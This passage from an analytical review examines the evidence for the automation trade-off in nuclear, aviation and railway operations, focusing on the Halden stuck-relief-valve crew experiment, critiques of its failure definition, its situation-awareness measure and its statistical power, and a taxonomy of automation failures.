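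Sarter and Schroeder's experiment has only one value in the table, but it is the best evidence among the four that the trade-off can occur with professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves classify it as a study of complex scenarios in a full-scope simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had the display that identified the problem, and nine had the one that recommended a response. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but pilots with an inaccurate display did worse than those with no aid, especially if it recommended a response or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

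The meta-analysis omits the harm from wrong advice, a result that favours the analysts' hypothesis. By their own rules, it belonged under situation awareness, but they left that cell blank. Jamieson and Skraaning copied the blank into a table that they used to argue against the forecasts.

This was a single experiment with small groups, and it tested only one step up in automation, from describing a problem to recommending a response. The accuracy of the displays also varied from one approach to the next, so the pilots probably saw wrong information more often than they would in regular flying. That should have made them more cautious, so the harm might be greater with a display that was almost always right.

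### Whether expertise made a difference

Onnasch and her colleagues wrote that differences in expertise did not moderate the trade-off, meaning that they did not make it stronger or weaker. They treated only three of the four studies as studies of experts, because Calhoun's participants were new to the task. The averages for routine performance depend greatly on such choices:

| Studies counted as expert | Their average | Average of the rest |
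|---|---|---|
| All four | .05 | .66 |
| All except Calhoun's | .33 | .55 |
| Only the controllers and pilots | .50 | .51 |

The last row best matches the participants' actual jobs, and under that grouping expertise makes no difference to the average. But the .50 is the average of a 0 and a 1, and the 0 is doubtful. Even with all four studies, the 95% confidence interval for the average covers the whole range from −1 to +1, so the meta-analysis could have missed a very large effect of expertise on routine performance.

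The analysis had even less chance of finding a moderating effect of expertise on performance after a failure, where the controllers were the only professionals. The eight student studies have correlations from −1 to +.33, and the controllers' value of 0 falls within that range. This one value is compatible with expertise removing the harm completely or having no effect on it. Designers therefore can't assume from the analysts' statement about moderation that the student results apply to professionals.

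### What the non-significant trends are worth

Endsley's main reply to the re-tabulation was that the experiments were too small and that their trends generally favoured the trade-off. She noted that Calhoun's study had six participants, whose performance with unreliable automation tended to be slower at higher levels (*p* = .16), and that Cummings and Mitchell's had three people at each level. She did not discuss Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, which would have helped her case more than any of the others.

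She is right about sample size. An experiment that compares two groups of three people has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the groups differ by about three standard deviations. For comparison, the average heights of men and women differ by about two standard deviations.

Results that miss significance separately can also be significant when combined. Endsley gives two-tailed *p* values of .16 for Calhoun's experiment and .14 for the controllers'. If the two experiments are independent and both found the predicted harm, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine *p* values, gives a one-tailed value of about .03, so chance alone would seldom produce two results this strong in the predicted direction.

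That calculation would be more persuasive if someone had chosen the two results before seeing them and if both came from simple comparisons of two conditions. Calhoun's probably did not, because the experiment had three levels. The calculation also has little bearing on the dispute, because Calhoun's participants were not experts at the task and the controllers' result concerns the difference between an aid and no aid.

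In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, participants at the highest level of automation had the best situation awareness and did at least as well as the others on most measures of performance. Endsley cannot use the experiment's near-significant result to support the trade-off, because these opposing trends would have to count too. The critics' zeros are no stronger as evidence that there is no effect. If two levels of automation truly differed by a full standard deviation, an experiment with three people at each level would still find no significant difference about five times in six.

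## Nuclear control-room simulator experiments from 1998 to 2009

Much of the critics' scepticism comes from experiments that other people designed. Between 1997 and 2009 the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, ran nine studies of how operators work with automation, nearly all of them in its own simulator laboratory. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a talk about their loss of faith in the models, Jamieson and Skraaning selected the four studies that concerned levels of automation, reran the statistics and reinterpreted the results in light of later research. Ann Britt Skjerve, Maren Helene Rø Eitrheim and Gisle Andresen were the principal investigators of the original studies. All four studies predate the 2014 meta-analysis, so none was designed to test the trade-off as the meta-analysis formulated it.

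### Sorting scenarios by level in 1998

In the 1998 study, the researchers assumed that the level of automation in a real plant can't be separated from the work itself. Handling a leak, for example, involves different automatic devices from starting up a reactor. They thought that giving operators the same task with more or less automation would produce artificial results, so they looked for realistic scenarios that already differed in automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer developed six scenarios, classified them by level of automation and by complexity, and adjusted them for a better fit.

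This made the scenarios realistic but the results hard to interpret. If operators did worse in the highly automated scenarios, the cause could be the automation or any other feature of those scenarios. The reanalysis gave ambiguous results, and Jamieson and Skraaning wondered whether the three experts had misclassified some of the scenarios.

The researchers tried to check the classification against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. Controllers regulated quantities such as temperature and pressure, and programs switched groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence. Limitations and protections kept the plant within its operating and safety limits, and interlocks blocked actions that would have been dangerous at the time. The records for each scenario covered the number of devices involved, how long they were active, and "manual replacements", the work people did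 in place of a device.

One index counted the activities of the controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the number of manual replacements. Another used durations instead of counts. Others combined counts and durations, ignored the manual work, or treated each kind of device separately. The indexes gave conflicting results and did not match the experts' classification. Jamieson and Skraaning could obtain almost any classification they wanted by changing the formula.

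Measuring automation by duration can rank two scenarios differently from measuring it by count. Suppose a single controller runs for an hour in one scenario, and ten programs run for a minute each in another. The first is six times as automated by duration, but the second is ten times as automated by count.

Jamieson and Skraaning offered what they called a pessimistic interpretation, that level and work seem inseparable in real life and that level may be an abstraction with no basis in reality. The evidence is too weak to support this interpretation. Level includes authority, but the records showed only how busy the devices were. A protection system that shuts down a reactor once has more authority than a controller that adjusts a valve all day. The mismatch could therefore mean that activity is a poor measure of level.

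Asking several teams of experts to classify the same scenarios independently would have been a more direct test. There are 20 ways to divide six scenarios into three high and three low, so two teams that were guessing would agree completely one time in 20. The 1998 study had a single team, so it does not show whether other experts would have agreed. The exercise supports a narrower complaint, that the models include no rule for combining the work of many devices into one level.

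### Looking for operators who had lost track in 2009

In the 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power and did some basic monitoring along the way. The operators' job was to help when something failed. They were not used to automation that actively controlled a whole plant, and the researchers expected some of them to fall out of the loop.

To find events in which operators dropped out of the loop, the researchers looked for outliers in the data, such as unusually low situation awareness or unusually poor performance. During the sessions, a process expert also pressed buttons to mark when a crew seemed to drop out of the loop and when it returned. Video, simulator logs and interviews supplied further evidence. Experts filtered the possible events down to 17 probable ones, compared with 127 cases in which the operators appeared to be in the loop,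 and then examined the 17 individually. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance under high automation had not occurred.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it seems to have had no low-automation condition. It varied the staffing, the overview displays, the complexity of the scenarios and how much the displays revealed about the automation, while the level of automation stayed high. It could therefore show whether high automation produced obvious lapses, but not whether it produced more than manual operation would have.

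Searching for outliers would also miss an effect shared by all crews. If high automation had made every crew ten seconds slower, none would have stood out. The method is suited to finding rare, dramatic lapses, but 144 cases are too few to rule out even those. If none of the 17 events was genuine, there were no lapses in the 144 cases. Assuming the cases were independent, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true lapse rate is then about 2%, which could still be worrying in a control room.

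### The first procedure experiment

The other two studies compared several degrees of automation, so they came closer to testing the trade-off. Both concerned procedures, the step-by-step instructions that nuclear operators follow in situations from routine tests to emergencies. A computerised procedure system shows the steps on a screen and can take over parts of the work at any of the four stages. It can fetch the readings a step requires, check whether they meet the step's conditions, indicate what to do next, and operate the equipment.

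Jamieson and Skraaning ranked the versions in each experiment by profiling them against the four-stage model and an engineering standard for computerised procedures. The standard dates from 2011 and the experiments from about 2002, so they must have made these profiles long after the data were collected.

The first experiment used a full-scope simulator in France belonging to the electricity company EDF. Its measures included scenario duration, fault detection time, and OPAS, a performance score for which process experts compare operators' actions with those specified beforehand. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, *F*(2,10) = 6.80. *F* compares the differences between conditions with those expected from chance alone, and a value this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. The degree of automation had no significant effect on situation awareness, workload,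 or performance after a failure.

The result for routine performance agrees with the trade-off. The degree of automation accounted for about 58% of the relevant variation in efficiency, a very large effect, although some of it may reflect only that a computer completes steps faster than a person.

The three null results are much less informative. If every participant worked under all three conditions, the 10 in *F*(2,10) implies that there were six participants. With six people, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. A harmful effect would have had to be large and consistent from person to person to show up.

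Jamieson and Skraaning listed other possible reasons for the null results. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Anyone who ignored the procedures would have worked by hand in every condition. The original report also included a call for "more sensitive and valid measures". However, a table later in the same talk lists the participants as licensed operators and places the experiment among the evidence from complex work. If most of them were engineers, the experiment is weak evidence of how professional crews perform.

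### Eight licensed crews and a stuck valve

The second procedure experiment corrected several of these faults and became the main empirical evidence in the dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning published it in *Human Factors* in 2020, but the data come from 2002. Eight licensed three-person crews worked in a full-scope simulator at the Halden laboratory.

The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, whose valves open to let out steam when the pressure is too high and must then close again. A relief valve that stuck open was part of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Each crew completed four scenarios, one by hand and one at each of three degrees of procedure automation. A valve failed to close in every scenario, but the valve and the cause of the fault varied. The procedure system itself kept working throughout. One of the main points of dispute became whether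 such a fault counts as the kind of failure the trade-off is about.

Each crew worked under all four conditions, so differences in skill between crews could not be mistaken for effects of automation. However, the valve faults in some scenarios were probably harder to diagnose than those in others, and Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged the criticism that this variation could have made real effects harder to detect.

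The researchers measured how quickly crews responded to the fault and scored their performance with OPAS. They assessed situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), in which operators judged after each scenario whether each of eight plant readings had been important. Operators who understood what was happening should know which readings mattered. The operators also rated their workload, how well they and the automation had cooperated, and how much out-of-the-loop difficulty they had in carrying out the procedure.

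The last column of the table gives partial eta-squared, the share of the variation in scores that the degree of automation accounts for after differences between people are removed. These values are calculated from the *F* statistics.

| Outcome | Change as degree of automation rose | *F*(3,63) | Partial eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Improved | 2.68 | .11 |
| Workload | No significant effect | – | – |
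| Response time and OPAS score after the valve fault | No significant effect | – | – |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worsened | 14.69 | .41 |
| Rated out-of-the-loop difficulty | Increased | 5.12 | .20 |

The improvement in situation awareness is the strongest result against the trade-off, because it contradicts one prediction and weakens the usual reason for the prediction about failures.

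### How large the effect on situation awareness was

The talk gives an effect size of .30 for situation awareness, which does not match its *F* statistic. Partial eta-squared can be calculated from *F* and its two degrees of freedom:

3 × 2.68 / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = .11.

The same formula gives the published effect sizes for the other two ratings, .41 and .20. According to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article, the .30 differs because it comes from a linear contrast, which tests whether scores rise steadily from the manual condition to the highest degree of automation.

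Both figures can be correct. The overall test compares the differences between the four conditions with all the random variation in the scores. The linear contrast compares the upward trend only with how much that trend differs between operators, which should be about a third of the total random variation. If nearly all the improvement followed a straight line, the same improvement that accounts for 11% of the variation in the first calculation would account for about 28% in the second, which is close to the reported figure.

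The overall test just misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .054), but the linear contrast is well within it. Its effect size of .30 corresponds to an *F* of about 9 with 1 and 21 degrees of freedom, or a *p* value of about .007. Testing for a steady trend is reasonable here because the trade-off predicts one, though in the opposite direction. The improvement on this questionnaire is therefore probably real. But the talk lists .30 beside .20 and .41, which makes the effect on situation awareness look larger than the effect on out-of-the-loop difficulty, when it is only about half as large if both are measured in the same way.

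The degrees of freedom also indicate that the analysis treated the 24 operators, who worked in eight crews of three, as separate sources of evidence. If the analysis separated the three crew positions, the second number should be 3 × (24 − 3), or 63, which matches the reported value. But the members of each crew went through the same events together. If they tended to give similar answers, all three significant results are somewhat less certain than they appear.

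The 2018 table of studies from complex work overstates the result further. It gives this experiment a correlation of +1 between degree of automation and situation awareness. Under the 2014 meta-analysis's scoring rules, that score requires all six pairs of conditions to differ significantly. An *F* of 2.68 is too small for that if each comparison uses the experiment's overall error. If awareness rose evenly across the four conditions, only the manual condition and the highest degree of automation would differ significantly from each other, and the correlation would be about .41.

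The same table puts a 0 for this experiment under routine performance and leaves the column for performance after a failure blank. By 2020 the classification had changed. Wickens and colleagues quote the journal article's statement that the study included no measure of routine performance, and the article's abstract describes the null result as one about failures. The change is understandable, since a stuck valve is a plant failure that occurs while the procedure system is working normally. But a reader of the 2018 table would have taken the experiment as evidence that automation does not help routine work, which the experiment did not test.

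### What the operators' experience adds

The crews' reports were closer to what the trade-off predicts. As the procedures became more automated, operators felt that cooperation with the system got worse and that staying in the loop got harder. These were the two largest effects for which the talk gives figures. The journal article nevertheless concluded that the results "fail to provide any support" for the trade-off, discounting these ratings because measured performance did not fall.

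Three explanations could reconcile the ratings with the performance results. The crews may have noticed a real problem and compensated for it, though their workload ratings show no sign of extra effort. Performance may have fallen too little for the experiment to detect, which is plausible because response times were recorded for whole crews, giving only eight values per condition, compared with 24 for the ratings. Or the operators may just have disliked a system that changed the way they worked. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters to a designer because, if crews were compensating, the harm might appear in a busier situation.

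Situation awareness also rose in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, in which the students had no second task. Working through a test procedure may have left the crews similarly free to concentrate on one thing. The lack of competing demands may therefore explain their improvement better than expertise or the complexity of the plant does. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give some crews a second task.

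The first procedure experiment tested all four forecasts, and the second tested three. Of the seven results, one agreed with the trade-off, one contradicted it, and five were not significant. Jamieson and Skraaning called the findings inconsistent with the trade-off, which is fair for situation awareness in the second experiment. For the rest, it would be more accurate to say that the experiments did not find the predicted harm and were unlikely to detect it unless it was large.

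### Later tests in realistic settings

Evidence from outside nuclear power better supports at least one forecast. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared levels of automation in railway signalling. They noted that researchers had usually studied automation with simple laboratory tasks. Workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. A middle level provided much of the benefit and might be cheaper and simpler.

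This workload effect did not appear in either Halden procedure experiment. It was also absent from the 2018 table, which was not based on a new search for research on complex work. During a railway disruption, as with a stuck valve in a power station, the automation can keep working while the situation around it gets worse. The study therefore supports the prediction about workload but does not show what happens when the automation fails.

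Later studies also examined automated procedures. Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, compared ways of automating procedures for space crews, who will have to work more independently of Earth on long missions. One was fully manual, as in the Halden experiment. For the US nuclear regulator, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, examined how the level of automation and task demands affect workload, performance and trust in simulated plant operations. Several of the same researchers studied workload and trust again in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025). Trust matters to whether operators use a system, but the trade-off includes no prediction about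 it. An experiment on procedures can test the prediction about failures only if something fails while people are using the procedures.

Researchers have also studied the automation's transparency, meaning what operators can see of it rather than how much it does. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) used a full-scope nuclear simulator to test the principle that the interface should let operators directly observe the automation's responsibilities, goals and activities. This bears on Wickens's suggestion that better displays could prevent much of the harm from a failure. Testing that suggestion would require varying transparency and degree of automation together.

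The question is becoming more pressing for the nuclear industry. According to *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), advanced reactors are close to deployment and have economic reasons to be considered for heavier automation than existing plants. A testbed that lets researchers change the level of automation would make it easier to run the comparison that the 2009 experiment lacked.

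The Halden researchers have turned from degrees of automation to kinds of failure. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a programme of experiments, planned to run until 2026, on a simulator of a small modular reactor. The scenarios involve what Skraaning and Jamieson call systemic failures, in which the automation may be working as designed. For example, it may compensate for a faulty component and so hide the fault from the operators, or two automatic systems may work against each other. The researchers want to find out how such failures affect performance and safety, and which measures help operators deal with them.

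The failures in these experiments should be more realistic than a sudden, unexplained loss of the automation. But the experiments' stated aims do not include comparing degrees of automation, so they could show that systemic failures are dangerous without showing whether more automation makes those failures worse. The studies are also small, and operators take part one at a time, so like the first procedure experiment they do not study how crews perform.

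## Whether the nuclear experiment was a fair test

In December 2019, Wickens and colleagues sent *Human Factors* five objections to the experiment in which eight licensed crews dealt with a stuck relief valve. They admired its realism but did not accept the conclusion that the trade-off has "little to offer designers" of complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection in *The Harder They Fall* and kept their conclusion. In 2024 Endsley rejected one of the five objections, supported the other four and added several of her own. Loft agreed with some of the criticisms but was more sympathetic to the experimenters.

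The null result for performance after the valve fault and the gain in situation awareness both count against the trade-off. A flaw in the experiment that could have hidden harm to performance would not necessarily explain the gain in awareness, so the objections have to be weighed against each result separately.

Skraaning and Jamieson described the scenarios more fully in 2024. Each had three phases. In the first, the crew spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The remedy was to close a separate block valve. In the second phase, a disturbance such as a leak in the turbine hall brought the relief system into use, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.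 In the third phase, the reactor shut down automatically and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

### A fault in the plant, not in the procedure system

Wickens and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a computer aid that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. They predict that surgeons with a more automated aid will do worse if the aid breaks down or makes an error. This prediction does not cover a patient who starts to bleed while the aid is working normally. In their view, the stuck valve was like the bleeding, a problem in the plant rather than in the automation. For a proper test, the experimenters would have had to make the procedure system disappear, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical state of the relief system.

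The distinction matters because a working aid can help people deal with a fault elsewhere. A procedure system that checks whether each valve has closed may show the crew which one hasn't. If more automation also leaves the crew less involved, the help and the harm could cancel out, and the experiment would find no difference. Wickens and colleagues thought a more automated system might even help crews handle such faults better.

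The procedure system itself had no fault, but it could not go on to the next step because the valve had not closed. Endsley accepted the case as representative of many automation failures. She had good reason to, because the accidents she cites as evidence for the trade-off include cases in which automation received inaccurate inputs or was used in a situation its designers had not provided for. A definition of failure that excluded the valve case would also exclude many of those accidents.

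Skraaning and Jamieson made a similar complaint in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, arguing that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Wickens and colleagues used the narrow definition against Skraaning and Jamieson's experiment. The broad one comes from Sebok and Wickens, who in 2017 counted any automation behaviour that the operator does not expect as a failure. If defenders of the trade-off could use the broad definition to claim accidents as support and the narrow one to dismiss null results, almost no evidence could count against the trade-off.

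The objection still weakens the null result for performance. A stuck valve can be a typical plant fault and also one that a working procedure system helps people solve. The objection weakens the finding on situation awareness less. The usual explanation is that people lose track while the automation is working, so it should not matter which part fails later. But the operators answered the questionnaire only after the scenario ended, and by then a working aid could have helped them understand the fault.

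### Three classes of automation failure

To replace both definitions, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy that sorts automation failures into three classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A single component or function of the automation | The system loses power |
| Systemic failure | The interplay between the automation and the sensors, equipment or other automation around it | A faulty sensor triggers an automatic action |
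| Breakdown of interaction | The fit between the automation's design and the people who use it | The system enters a mode that its operators cannot see |

A separate category covers human and organisational slips, such as accidentally switching off the automation. The stuck valve fits best in the systemic class because the procedure system worked as designed but the equipment it depended on did not.

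The case for counting systemic failures is strong. van Paassen and colleagues describe how the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor indicated too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. In two fatal crashes, the sensor was wrong and the software did what its designers had specified. A person who had watched the same signal during a normal take-off and climb would have concluded that the sensor was faulty. van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators regard any fault that deprives them of the automation's support as a failure of the automation, even though an engineer might not count the sensor as part of it.

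Experimenters seldom study failures of this kind. Kanaan and Donmez, two of the 2024 commentators, reviewed 164 studies of vehicle automation and matched 93 failure events to the taxonomy. They classified 82 as breakdowns of interaction, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, and found only two studies of systemic failures. Their count supports the complaint that experiments lack variety, but it contradicts Skraaning and Jamieson's suggestion that researchers almost always use one elementary failure, the sudden, unexplained loss of an automatic function.

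Endsley wrote that the taxonomy confuses causes with effects and that its categories overlap. For example, if an operator accidentally switches off the automation because its controls are badly designed, the event could be classed as a slip or as a breakdown of interaction. Loft also found overlaps and noted that some failures fit none of the classes. In experiments on the control of uncrewed vehicles, an aid may give wrong advice because a commander's intentions have changed or fog has closed a route, even though its software and sensors are working properly.

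The criticism most relevant to the valve experiment is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Endsley pointed out that the taxonomy has 13 categories but no such evidence for any of them. Pritchett, who studies flight operations, argued that the cause of a failure often makes no difference to operators at first. They have to stabilize the system, often by switching off the automation and doing its work themselves, and can look for the cause later. If she is right, results from one kind of failure should often carry over to another. The stuck valve seems to be an exception, because switching off the procedure system would not have closed it.

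Others wanted a different kind of analysis. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* placed failures within a larger system of many people and machines. Caldwell, who writes about spaceflight, thought that both the narrow and broad definitions were logically flawed and that researchers should study failures of the whole system, not just the automation. Chiou's *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) favoured several definitions side by side. She also worried that phrases such as "human performance challenges" could lead people to blame operators. Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argued that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed.

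Skraaning and Jamieson replied that many of these criticisms concerned aims they never had. They said their taxonomy was meant to help researchers design more realistic experiments, so it did not have to explain causes or guide design. They added some of the mechanisms that commentators had suggested, including failures caused by a lack of foresight in design, and reworded parts that might seem to blame operators. They resisted broadening the taxonomy further because a concept that covers every bad outcome would be too vague to test. They also noted that none of the 15 commentaries had defended the way experimenters usually simulate failures.

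They accepted Endsley's point about the missing evidence and said that their current experiments would address it. IFE (2023), the Norwegian institute where Skraaning works, published the programme of a September 2023 meeting of the Halden project, which already lists a talk on how operators respond to systemic failures. Until such results are available, the taxonomy supports treating the stuck valve as a realistic automation failure, but it gives no reason to expect the valve to affect people in the same way as the breakdown of an aid.

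### Asking which readings mattered

After each scenario, operators completed IPAQ, a situation-awareness questionnaire on which they rated the importance of plant readings on a six-point scale. The experimenters then scored each rating only by whether it agreed with plant experts' judgement, because using the difference between the two scores had produced misleading results.

Endsley's method, which she and Kaber used in 1999, freezes the simulation and asks participants about the situation at that moment, such as whether a valve is open or what the pressure is. Wickens and colleagues consider this kind of knowledge the most relevant to recovering from a failure. An operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues therefore thought that IPAQ had measured a different aspect of awareness from the one the trade-off is about,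 and that it partly reflected general knowledge of the plant.

General knowledge cannot explain the gain by itself, because each operator brought the same knowledge to all four conditions. The displays are a more plausible explanation. A more automated procedure system can fetch the readings each step requires, and operators may learn which readings matter by seeing them singled out on a screen. Their scores would then rise even if they paid less attention to the values. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the finding is true and has little relevance to the forecast.

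The timing of the questionnaire is another weakness. Endsley argued that operators who answer at the end of a scenario may report what they have worked out by then, not what they understood when the valve stuck. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve stuck repeatedly, so the operators did not have to recall a single event from much earlier. They added that experienced people keep updating their memory of a task as it develops, a point Endsley had also made. These replies make forgetting less likely, but they do not answer her objection, because three encounters with the same fault gave crews more time to work out what was happening, and the questionnaire could not show how long that took.

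Endsley also called IPAQ an unvalidated measure documented only in two unpublished reports. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that, despite years of work, no measure of situation awareness has been validated enough for use in industrial process control. IPAQ grew out of an earlier method that used eye tracking to record how much attention operators paid to the important parts of their displays. Scores on the earlier method correlated with scores on a questionnaire that interrupts the task, at −.52 in one study and −.53 in another. These correlations are fairly strong. Skraaning and Jamieson do not explain the minus signs, which may only reflect how the scores were calculated, and they give no comparable figures for IPAQ.

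Loft sympathized with the choice of a questionnaire. Stopping a realistic simulation interferes with the work, and professionals often dislike it. Some researchers also think of situation awareness as knowing where to find information rather than being able to recite it, and a questionnaire about important readings is closer to that idea. But he doubted that yes-or-no judgements made afterwards could measure the awareness people need while monitoring automation. The coarse scoring is the lesser problem, because it adds noise, which makes a real difference between conditions harder to detect.

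One of Endsley's arguments against the gain is mistaken. She doubted it because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. But those intervals include differences between operators, which do not matter when each operator's own scores are compared across conditions. If eight people scored from 1 to 8 with one system and each scored exactly one point higher with another, the intervals for the two averages would mostly overlap, even though everyone improved by the same amount.

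Jamieson and Skraaning also accused their critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis had counted behavior such as following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness. The accusation is fair, but a poor measure in the meta-analysis does not make IPAQ a better one. None of these objections affects the null result for performance, which the experimenters measured separately, but they make it hard to treat the gain as refuting the forecast. The gain is reasonable evidence that operators with more automated procedures had a better idea of which readings mattered, but weak evidence about whether they knew what those readings were.

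Tao, a nuclear engineer, found contrary evidence in similar work comparing paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. At the high level of automation, performance was good and mental workload was lower, but situation awareness was worse. This suggests that automating procedures does not always improve awareness in nuclear work.

### Eight crews

Both Wickens and colleagues and Endsley argued that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a researcher takes each crew's response time at the highest degree of automation and subtracts its time when working by hand, which gives eight differences. The standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √8, or about 0.35 standard deviations. With eight crews, the average has to be 2.36 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. To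 reach that point in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be about 3.3 standard errors:

3.3 × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations.

If the standard deviation were 30 seconds, the experiment would reliably detect a slowdown of about 35 seconds. It would miss a 15-second slowdown more than three-quarters of the time, and a researcher would need 34 crews to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test for a steady trend across all four conditions is slightly more sensitive, but it still requires a change of about one standard deviation from the lowest condition to the highest.

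Jamieson and Skraaning replied that calculating power from the results of a finished experiment is a questionable practice. They are right when the researcher assumes that the true difference equals the observed one, because the calculated power then depends only on the *p* value and adds no information. The calculation above avoids this problem because it estimates how large a difference eight crews could detect, regardless of what the experiment found.

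They gave a better answer with a second analysis, which Endsley did not discuss. They conceded that statistical power may have been somewhat weak for response time and task performance, and added equivalent data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The effects of the degree of automation were again far from significant (*p* = .78 for response time and *p* = .70 for performance), and they reported 94% power for the new analysis.

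This makes a large harmful effect less likely. But power depends on the size of the effect being tested for, and their 2024 account does not give the effect size used to calculate the 94%. If the additional data came from the same eight crews, it would also have reduced the noise in each crew's results without showing how other crews might differ. A confidence interval would be more useful to designers. With a *p* value well above .05, the interval could run from 5 seconds faster to 10 seconds slower, which would be reassuring, or extend to 60 seconds slower, which would not.

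Loft writes that Jamieson and Skraaning also saw no logical reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, particularly because they suspected that the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. But an experiment with eight crews could not have confirmed that suspicion, even if it is right, because a moderate effect would probably have produced a non-significant result too.

The objection about low statistical power considerably weakens the null result, though less so after the second analysis. It does not account for the gain in situation awareness, which was significant despite the small sample. However, small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, so the true gain may be smaller than the measured gain.

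Jamieson and Skraaning invited this criticism by putting the word "absence" in their article's title. In their advice to the profession, they wrote more carefully that realistic experiments had shown "thus far no reliable pattern" of effects on performance, workload or awareness.

### Measuring the evidence for no effect

Loft proposed using Bayes factors to resolve the argument about null results. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under another, so researchers can use it to measure support for "no effect" as well as for an effect. On the scale Loft cites, a factor above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong. He suggested using the method in future experiments and applying it to the valve experiment and the earlier studies of professionals.

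Calculating a Bayes factor requires an assumption about how large the effect would be if it existed. Under a common default, the effect is as likely to be below 0.7 standard deviations as above. In a test that allows effects in either direction, the best possible result for "no effect" is an average difference of exactly zero between two conditions. With that result, the eight crews in the valve experiment would have given a Bayes factor of 3.0 in favor of no effect, which is only on the border of weak evidence. Reaching 10 with the same average difference would have required more than 120 crews.

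Skraaning and Jamieson found the method attractive but worried that the starting assumptions could be highly subjective. The worry is justified here. Suppose a defender of the trade-off expects a smaller effect, as likely to be below 0.2 standard deviations as above. The same data from eight crews, with an average difference of zero, would then give a Bayes factor of only 1.5. The two sides would have to agree on an assumption before they saw the data. Still, the method shows where they disagree, because each side has to state the effect size it expects.

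### The operators' own ratings

As the procedures became more automated, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Wickens and colleagues objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down these ratings because the ratings did not fit their argument. Wickens's group wrote that the questions were directly about the effects the trade-off is supposed to produce, and that if the answers were of no use to designers, it was unclear why they had been collected.

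Loft gave a reason to take the ratings seriously even though performance did not fall. Experts manage their workload by changing how they work, for example by postponing a less important task or accepting a good-enough result. To do this, they need a sense of how close they are to their limits. They may have been uneasy about the more automated versions because they judged that an additional demand or an unexpected event would be too much for them.

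Skraaning and Jamieson replied that if they trusted operators' opinions blindly, there would be no need for experiments. The operators may have been unfamiliar with the new system or hostile to it, or the experimenters may have influenced their answers. They also argued that the trade-off does not predict how people feel about cooperating with automation or being out of the loop.

The last argument is correct but too strict. Researchers often test the workload forecast with people's own ratings, as this experiment did. Ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty are at least as close to the proposed explanation as workload ratings are.

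These ratings mainly affect the interpretation of the gain in situation awareness. The same operators who became better at identifying the important readings also found it harder to stay in the loop. The two findings are compatible if IPAQ measured knowledge of what was important and the ratings reflected how well operators could follow events, which is roughly the distinction Wickens and colleagues drew. The ratings are also a reason to look for harm to performance under more difficult conditions, but they are not evidence that the experiment's null result on performance was wrong.

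### No measure of routine performance

Wickens and colleagues concluded that the valve experiment could not fully evaluate the trade-off because it did not measure routine performance. This is true, but a finding that recovery did not get worse as automation increased would still contradict the trade-off's prediction about failures, whether or not its prediction about routine work was right.

Measuring routine performance would also have let the experimenters check whether the four versions of the procedure system changed the work. If crews performed the routine test equally well with all four, perhaps because they double-checked everything the system did, there would be little reason to expect a difference after the fault. The first phase lasted about half an hour, so the experimenters could have timed the work before the valve stuck.

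The ratings partly make up for the missing check. Operators would hardly have rated cooperation and difficulty so differently if the versions had all been similar to use. The lack of this routine check therefore weakens the null result only slightly, and it does not clearly affect the gain in situation awareness.

### Repeated faults and competing work

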